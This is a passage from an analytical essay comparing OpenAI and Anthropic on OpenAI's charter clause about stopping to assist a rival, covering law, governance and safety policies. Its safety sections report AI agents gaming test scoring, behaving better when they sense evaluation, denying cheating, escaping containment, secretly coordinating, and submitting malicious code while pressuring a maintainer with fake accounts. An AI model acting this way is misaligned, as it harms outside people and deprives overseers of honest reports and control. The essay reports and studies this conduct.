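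Critics doubt that such a board would ever decide against the company. *OpenAI Report Card* says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits under this arrangement. That may be too pessimistic, since the safety committee has delayed models, though delaying a product for a few weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete.

For about six months, according to Willison, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required a panel of independent experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI could appoint a similar panel to assess rivals once or twice a year and publish the results.

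The panel would need comparable evidence from both companies, and getting it now seems more feasible. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman promised to match this, although OpenAI's first pilots gave evaluators less. If the same evaluators worked inside both companies, they could compare how capable the unreleased models were and how carefully each company handled them.

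Evaluators would find it harder to decide whether a rival is "value-aligned", because that depends on what the company would do with AGI. OpenAI could list the facts it would consider, such as who controls the rival and what its investors are entitled to. Without such a list, OpenAI's directors could reject any competitor on grounds that outsiders couldn't check.

### Whether a small laboratory's promise binds a large company

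Commentators disagree about the blogger's fourth premise. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the clause as still binding after the 2025 restructuring. Euronews (2026) reported that Altman's new principles omit it and said that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". Both go too far, because the clause remains in the charter, which OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general to keep publishing, but it is unclear whether anyone could make the company act on it.

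Even if the clause stands, OpenAI could argue that circumstances have changed too much for it to apply. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders, and standing aside would have disappointed some donors and researchers. It now has more than a billion users, and investors have put in tens of billions of dollars. If several other companies carried on, its withdrawal would also achieve less than it might have in 2018.

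The date of OpenAI's latest commitment weakens this argument. In October 2025, when investors valued the company at about $500 billion and ChatGPT was already one of the most popular products in the world, OpenAI undertook to keep publishing its charter. It could have asked the attorneys general for a charter without the clause. The original text gives OpenAI little support either, because the company expected to grow when it wrote the charter and meant the charter to last. OpenAI's size also makes the promise more valuable, because if one of the two leading laboratories drops out, the other has less reason to rush, while a small laboratory's exit would barely affect them.

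A better objection is that existing users would be hurt if OpenAI stopped competing, but it could stop training more capable models and keep serving the ones it has. People who use ChatGPT for work or advice would lose little at first. Many would move to better products over time, so OpenAI would shrink gradually, and its remaining revenue could pay for the help it gave Anthropic.

OpenAI's strongest reply is that its charter also forbids it to enable an undue concentration of power. If it handed its staff and chips to Anthropic, one company might control the most powerful technology in the world. In his 2026 principles, Altman warns against a future in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence, and a merger of two leading companies would bring that future closer. This objection applies mainly to a merger or a large transfer of computing power. OpenAI could share safety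 research without making Anthropic much more powerful, and it could attach conditions, such as public oversight of the combined project, to larger forms of help.

### What assisting could mean

OpenAI has not published a draft of any agreement to assist a rival. The table lists four ways OpenAI could help one, from easiest to hardest.

| Form of help | What OpenAI could do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
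| Safety research | Share methods, test results and accounts of failures | Some findings also reveal how to build stronger models |
| Staff | Lend researchers to Anthropic | They may refuse, or join another competitor |
| Computing power | Rent or give Anthropic chips and data-centre capacity | A gift would be very costly to shareholders, and OpenAI still has bills to pay |
| Merger | Combine the two companies | Competition authorities, both companies' boards and investors, and the OpenAI Foundation would have to agree |

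Competition law allows a company to leave a market on its own, so OpenAI could stop training new models without asking anyone. But American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors that one of them will leave a market as illegal, whatever their reasons. OpenAI would be safest if it stopped on its own and negotiated how to assist Anthropic afterwards, though a regulator might still suspect an unspoken deal.

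Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not escape the law by arguing that competition was unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic would be making much the same argument about AI.

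In September Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss safety. If the companies want legal protection just to talk, they would certainly want it before agreeing that one of them should stop competing. Constantin adds that the European Union can't grant such a waiver, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

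A merger would be even harder, because American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and combining the makers of the two highest-scoring models would be an obvious case for a challenge. Congress could pass an exemption for arrangements that prevent a dangerous race, but it would have to be confident that the companies were not using safety as an excuse to raise prices.

OpenAI's duties to shareholders are less of a barrier than they look. When the directors of a public benefit corporation put its public purpose ahead of profit, Delaware law protects their decision if they are informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it. If stopping counts as a safety decision, OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider profit. A board that withdrew from a dangerous race after careful study would therefore have a respectable defence. Giving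 Anthropic billions of dollars' worth of chips would be harder to defend if Anthropic could afford to rent them, so leasing them at a fair price would be better.

Investors could still complain that nobody had warned them OpenAI might stop competing. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before it sells shares to the public. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the coalition wrote that the company's value could reach $1 trillion. A promise to stop competing is a risk that a prospectus should explain. Disclosure would also strengthen the promise, because later shareholders could not say they were surprised by it.

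Curry (2026) reported in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 could give Anthropic more room for its own listing. The delay also gives OpenAI time to write down how the stop-and-assist clause would work while it has fewer shareholders to persuade.

Microsoft might also be an obstacle to a merger, because it is unclear whether the veto Amodei described in his notes survived the later revisions of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

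### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed joining forces at least once, though the idea did not get far. Days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to become OpenAI's chief executive.

People who sat on that board have given conflicting accounts. Ilya Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. He said that "practical obstacles" ended the talks. Marketing AI Institute, which summarised his testimony, thinks these probably involved the two companies' complicated agreements with investors. Sutskever also said that other directors had been much more supportive of the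 merger, and that Helen Toner, then a fellow director, had suggested it.

Toner publicly disputed this soon after the deposition came out. In her own deposition, which the court heard during the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and Amodei's appointment. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

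The board clearly considered a merger, but it is less clear who proposed it and how keen the directors were. Toner could have thought the idea worth discussing without having suggested it, and Sutskever could have mistakenly thought she was behind it because she showed interest. Both also had reasons to play down their part in a plan that would have put a competitor in charge of OpenAI.

The directors held the merger talks while looking for a chief executive during a crisis, and the accounts don't suggest that they had judged Anthropic to be close to AGI. The talks were therefore not an early use of the stop-and-assist clause. The merger would also have reversed the usual roles in assistance, since OpenAI was the company in trouble. Still, the talks are the best available evidence of how an attempt to use the clause might go. They failed quickly over practical problems that the two companies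 could have worked on in advance.

The crisis also showed how much depends on the staff. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that people had begun by leaving OpenAI and then started talking about creating a new company. He tried to make sure that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft instead. "I just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band," he said. If the board ordered OpenAI to stop competing today, many of its researchers could likewise continue their work elsewhere, leaving most of the people still in the race. The board would have a better chance of keeping them if staff had agreed to the plan beforehand and had interesting work to do on the rival's project.

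### What OpenAI's leaders have said about the clause since 2023

Altman mentioned the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, nine months before the board dismissed him. He described it as "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This wording is weaker than the charter's, because a company could help a rival with safety while still selling competing products. But it shows that he considered the clause part of OpenAI's plans at the time.

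OpenAI's leaders have said much less about it since. Insiders told The New Yorker that the charter no longer guides the company's behaviour, according to Tech Brew's summary of the magazine's 2026 investigation. The claim is broad and the insiders are unnamed in the summary, but it fits with Altman leaving the clause out of his new principles a few weeks later.

OpenAI's leaders have recently been more forthcoming about the race. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. But in November Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "drives progress" and "gives people choice". They want the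 leading companies to keep competing under shared limits, so that none has to drop out.

When several companies are nearly level, this may well be a better plan than the clause, because it slows all of them. But it depends on everyone else agreeing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe that they can't safely slow down on their own. In its charter, OpenAI promises to slow down on its own in one situation. If its leaders no longer think that would work, they should say so and propose an amendment, since the attorneys general accepted the restructuring partly because of the charter as written.

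## How OpenAI and Anthropic compare on the charter's four principles

The case for assisting Anthropic assumes that the company is value-aligned and safety-conscious, as the stop-and-assist clause requires. Anthropic never adopted OpenAI's charter, but its conduct can still serve the charter's aims better or worse than OpenAI's does. The two companies state similar goals. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

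Anthropic now faces much the same commercial pressures as OpenAI. It has grown from a small research group into a company with more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). It was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November, though its value later fell toward $1 trillion.

### Access, prices and advertising

The charter promises broadly distributed benefits, and OpenAI does better than Anthropic at reaching people. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, many of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic has concentrated more on business customers. A free product that a large part of the world uses is a good start on that promise.

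Anthropic has been cutting prices. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the company's best model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, less than it charged for the previous version. A token is a piece of a word, and at this rate it costs about a dollar for the model to read a 300-page novel. That is cheap for a business but still a barrier for people who can't pay at all.

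Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to exploit what users confide, whereas Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Anthropic is therefore ahead on avoiding conflicts of interest with its users, although OpenAI is ahead on wide access.

Both companies keep their most dangerous capabilities from the general public. Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and organisations can apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group.

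### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the US Department of Defense over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the talks collapsed and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI signed a contract that allowed "all lawful use".

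Anthropic clearly did better than OpenAI on the charter's promise not to enable undue concentration of power, because it gave up a major customer to keep an explicit limit on mass surveillance.

OpenAI says its contract also rules out both uses, so the two companies' limits might be nearly the same in practice. But an explicit limit matters most when the customer interprets the law differently or the law changes.

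Another objection is that a private company shouldn't decide what an elected government may do. Altman wrote in his 2026 principles that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes. The objection would be serious if one company controlled the only capable models, but Anthropic only declined to sell on certain terms, and the government was free to buy from another company and quickly did.

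### Lobbying, campaign money and investors

Anthropic has supported regulation less consistently than its reputation suggests. Critics say it tried to weaken European rules, New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. Anthropic asked California legislators to drop a proposed state agency from the bill and to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic therefore weakened the bill, but it was still more favourable to regulation than OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

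Their political spending supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes strict state rules. He gave the money personally, so his donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI than Anthropic's is about Anthropic.

Anthropic also sought investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI. He admitted this would look hypocritical. OpenAI has taken Emirati money too, so neither company has much of an advantage on this point.

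Since September, the companies' public positions have moved closer together. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes several chief executives calling for slower development. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Altman holds much the same position.

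### What the Responsible Scaling Policy promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The first version, from September 2023, grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under that system, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

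The table shows the main changes since then, drawn from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from dangerous abilities; doubled the time allowed between some assessments, from three months to six |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
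| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, shortly before it first applied ASL-3 to a model |
| February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Said it might pause even where the policy doesn't require it; let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews |
| July 2026 | Limited the right to see unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees; required public notice of each redaction |

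The February rewrite was by far the most important. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy specified the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and committed Anthropic to pausing if those protections weren't in place. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to meeting its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

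Some firm promises remain:

- Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- Outsiders will review a report if it covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.
- The board and the Trust must both approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.
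- An outside firm will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

In other cases, Amodei and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the precautions are good enough.

Anthropic has also made a promise that covers the case OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause leaves out, when the company making the promise is ahead. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research, and no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise will rarely apply, because Anthropic needs clear evidence that it is ahead and can resume once it no longer has a significant lead. Its recent lead on public benchmarks lasted about a week. Anthropic does not promise to help a rival that builds such a model first.

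OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is now stricter in one respect, since it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, the rule OpenAI followed with Astra. But the framework's April 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly discloses the change and that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

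*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the rewrite, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it is satisfied with its own arguments.

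The defence is accurate about the text, but a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it might require the company to act against its own interests. Anthropic withdrew the promise even though it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals don't, has not yet arisen. It did so openly and gave its reasons, which is better than how OpenAI treated its promise of computing power for Superalignment. But Anthropic's promise was more important, because it covered every dangerous model the company might build.

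### Safety ratings and cheating tests

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, gave both companies a C+ in its December 2025 safety index, with Anthropic slightly ahead. No company it rated scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. In the year since, both companies have rewritten policies and released much more capable models.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often, in 4.1 percent of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються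 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Still, the seven models that cheated least all came from the two companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash performed worst, cheating in 62.8 percent of runs.

Earlier in the year, the order was reversed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five older models hacking exercises with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8 to 9.1 percent. OpenAI's lowest rate was only 2.3 percentage points above Anthropic's highest. AISI ran one of the models 475 times, and if it ran the others about as often, chance could easily explain a gap that small.

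UK AISI found that the models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time.

OpenAI may have improved faster since then, but the tests also measured different things, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line said that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a low rate of misbehaviour can partly reflect a model behaving better when it believes it is being tested.

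Anthropic's own data add to this worry. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, internal signs linked the model's sense of being tested to a particular choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic has not shown whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse.

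The same doubt applies to OpenAI's scores, since GPT-6 Astra could also behave better when it recognises a test. Hiscott and Hendrycks also note concerns that Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI is ahead on the newest public numbers, but a gap of about three percentage points on one test is weak evidence that either company is safer.

### Break-ins by Claude and by OpenAI's models

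*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from both companies gained access to other organisations' systems in 2026. Anthropic has disclosed four such incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built all four tests and told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

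Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also shows how hard the incidents were to find. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on 30 July. That search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, while gathering material for the evaluator METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

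AISI's own testing of Claude Mythos 5 had a more troubling result. AISI gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

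When AISI replayed the scenario and told Claude that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. This weakens the excuse that Claude thought the targets were simulated. Newer Claude models attacked less, though they more often said they were being tested. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was larger. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had secretly shared a message board, and that hundreds of them joined the attack. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic also took unauthorised actions online in the British tests.

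Anthropic's incidents look less serious than OpenAI's as failures of containment, because Anthropic's models were mistakenly given a connection while OpenAI's broke out. But the two companies' incidents are similarly worrying as evidence of what the models will do when they can. Anthropic has partly drawn this conclusion itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

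### Technical leadership

Both companies meet the charter's third principle, which requires only that they be at the cutting edge, and their best models are roughly level. Leadership is a means to an end in the charter, so what each company does with it matters more. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it will otherwise lose to rivals. Such a plan could keep Anthropic in front, but it could also leave less time for precautions.

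### Safety publications and outside testing

Both companies publish a lot about their models' failures. Anthropic's risk reports must discuss the overall danger from its models, including internal-only models if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of how it changed Astra's training and why it delayed the model. Neither company is obviously hiding safety research that the other shares.

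OpenAI deserves credit for how it handled METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and took no payment. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more complete data. They say OpenAI removed almost nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Anthropic has also shared transcripts with METR, and it let AISI publish an independent report alongside Anthropic's own account of the British tests.

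Anthropic promised embedded evaluators more access than OpenAI gave in its November pilots, but OpenAI has named its evaluators and published the terms. The two companies can't be compared fairly on this until evaluators at both can say what they were allowed to see.

In 2025 each company also ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, which is the kind of cooperation the charter describes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but thought o3 behaved at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when uncertain, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

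### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation. That legal form alone does little to protect the company's purpose, because directors can balance that purpose against profit in many ways. It therefore matters who chooses the directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are supposed to have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Anthropic picked the original five, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no say in who is chosen.

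The Trust doesn't vote on anything else that goes to shareholders, such as a merger. On those matters, and in electing the other directors, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the share gave them extra voting power for the first time and was meant to protect them from outside shareholders. Many of Anthropic's business partners hold shares with no vote.

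Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can also overrule the Trust if employees, who have their own class of voting shares, agree. Anthropic had already said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is therefore well protected from investors acting alone, but much less protected from the people who run the company.

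| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can choose | All of them | A majority |
| Financial stake in the company | About 22 percent, plus a warrant | None |
| Power over a model's release | Its safety committee can halt one | It must approve some risk reports, along with the board |
| Who can act against it | Other shareholders can remove some directors, but not choose their replacements | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
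| Outside supervision | Two state attorneys general | None comparable |

OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust, especially over safety. The trustees are more independent in one respect, because they gain nothing when Anthropic's shares rise, whereas most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees might be more likely to catch a conflict of interest than a dangerous training run.

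Such powers can fail under pressure, as they did in 2023 when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's founders and staff might not need to make that threat, since they could outvote the Trust. That could also help safety, because the founders would need the support of employees, many of whom joined to make AI safer. But new staff may care less about safety than the early ones did, and everyone with shares has a reason to want the price to rise.

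### Departures from Anthropic

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has lost people who warned the public as they left. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. In an open letter, he wrote that the "world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He didn't accuse Anthropic of a specific failure, but said he had repeatedly seen, there and elsewhere, how hard it was to let values govern actions.

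Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), in The News International, reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days and that three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill. Coxon feared that AI could cause human extinction. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower and reports that he gave up his equity to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her.

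On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Nolan also interviewed three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

The same reasoning applies to people who left Anthropic. Coxon gave up a valuable stake weeks before the company went public, which is good evidence that he is sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was similar evidence at OpenAI. Sharma ran relevant safety work, as Jan Leike did at OpenAI. If Leike's resignation is a warning about OpenAI, then Sharma's is also some warning about Anthropic.

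But Leike named a specific failure, too little support for his team, and several colleagues backed him up with details about computing power. Sharma's letter was much more general. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he could judge the speed of development better than the quality of Anthropic's safety research. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that his complaint was about Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. He knew both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside, but his resignation is weak evidence of which is more careful.

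Anthropic also seems to lose fewer of its staff than OpenAI, though many of its employees are so new that this may not last. The departures from Anthropic are therefore weaker evidence against it than the 2024 departures are against OpenAI. Anthropic's changed scaling policy is a better reason for concern, and anyone can check it without relying on a former employee.

### Whether Anthropic can be trusted

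Critics argue that these changes fit a pattern. They say Amodei gave early investors the impression that Anthropic would stay near the frontier of AI capabilities without pushing it forward. Dustin Moskovitz, one of those investors, reportedly took this as a policy. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier, and its later models have regularly done the same. Some employees reply that holding back was only a general strategy. If so, Anthropic's leaders should have corrected the impression while it was helping them raise money.

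The critics also say that Anthropic's severance agreements once barred some departing staff from criticising the company or revealing that the ban existed, and that Anthropic changed the terms only after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. Anthropic's current policy forbids agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's terms were worse because they threatened equity that employees had already earned, but secrecy at both companies made it harder for outsiders to learn about safety problems.

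Some of Anthropic's former allies have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A company can be more careful than its rivals and still be the most dangerous if it develops very powerful AI first, so these researchers don't necessarily think Anthropic is less careful. But Adler was reporting other people's opinions, and OpenAI's models are equally capable, so it's hard to see why Anthropic would be much more likely to cause such a disaster.

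Anthropic argues that it has created a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as performance. It says a developer has to work with the most advanced models to study their dangers, and has to succeed commercially for others to copy its methods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

There is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz criticizes the new scaling policy but credits the original with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York then wrote the idea into law.

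However, if rivals copied Anthropic's promise to pause, they may also copy its argument for dropping that promise. The state laws limit this effect because they now require large developers to publish a safety framework whatever Anthropic does, but each company still writes its own.

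## The view that neither company can keep such promises while they race

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it thought less careful rivals would keep going. If that reasoning is sound, it also applies to OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause and to any other promise a company makes on its own that would put it at a disadvantage. Some critics therefore think that asking which of the two companies deserves more trust misses the problem. They argue that an AI company depends on people and partners who own shares in it and push it toward profit, and that a company that holds back alone falls behind.

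### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes the argument about shares. "Amoral drift" is Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for example by polluting more. Many shareholders would prefer a clean company, but each owns so few shares that one decision to sell hardly affects the outcome, so they don't feel responsible and they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect such a bid and make the company dirty themselves. Many directors also wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise profit, so drift can happen without any bidder.

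The usual defence is to move power from shareholders to directors who care about the mission. OpenAI did this with its nonprofit and Anthropic with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the chapter, both companies were guarding against the wrong people. An AI company can't work without scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power. A startup rarely has enough cash for them, so it pays partly in shares. Employees and suppliers with large stakes, termed "superstakeholders" in the chapter, want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company by leaving.

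Shares also change how much risk an employee wants the company to take. An employee paid only a salary gains little if a risk succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, while one with shares could become rich if it succeeds. AI researchers have little to fear from failure because another company will quickly hire them.

### The staff revolt of November 2023

The nonprofit board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had no shareholders and no duty to make a profit, so it was legally about as free as a board can be. But employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft assured them all of jobs. Microsoft was also central to the negotiations that brought Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

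Both groups had a lot of money at stake. Investors were pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. A few months after Altman returned, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft's share price had dropped on news of the dismissal. Microsoft also had a more direct hold on OpenAI, because it supplied the servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without them.

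These facts fit the theory, but they don't prove that money drove the revolt. Staff may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had explained so little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that it is speculating on this point. For the charter, the motive matters less than the result, which was that a board with full legal authority could not enforce its decision. An order to stop competing would be even harder to enforce, because it would deliberately reduce the value of everyone's shares.

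There is also evidence that owning shares doesn't determine what employees want. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If enough employees threatened to leave over safety, the leverage that restored Altman could also make a company more careful.

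Anthropic's stock market listing brings it closer to the public company in Hart and Zingales's model. The founders' votes would probably defeat a hostile bidder, but the value of employees' shares now changes daily. So far investors have not punished caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced a new waiting period for its models, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *AI*. This is weak evidence, because the wait is only two weeks and may cost the company very little.

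The chapter considers ways to fix the problem inside a company. One is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. But whoever measures safety would gain power over everyone's pay. Performance shares also typically pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another idea is to raise cash for salaries by selling bonds that the company needn't repay if it sticks to its mission, but few investors would want them. The chapter concludes that people who think AI is a serious threat should not leave the solution to private arrangements.

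### Whether founding Anthropic worsened the race

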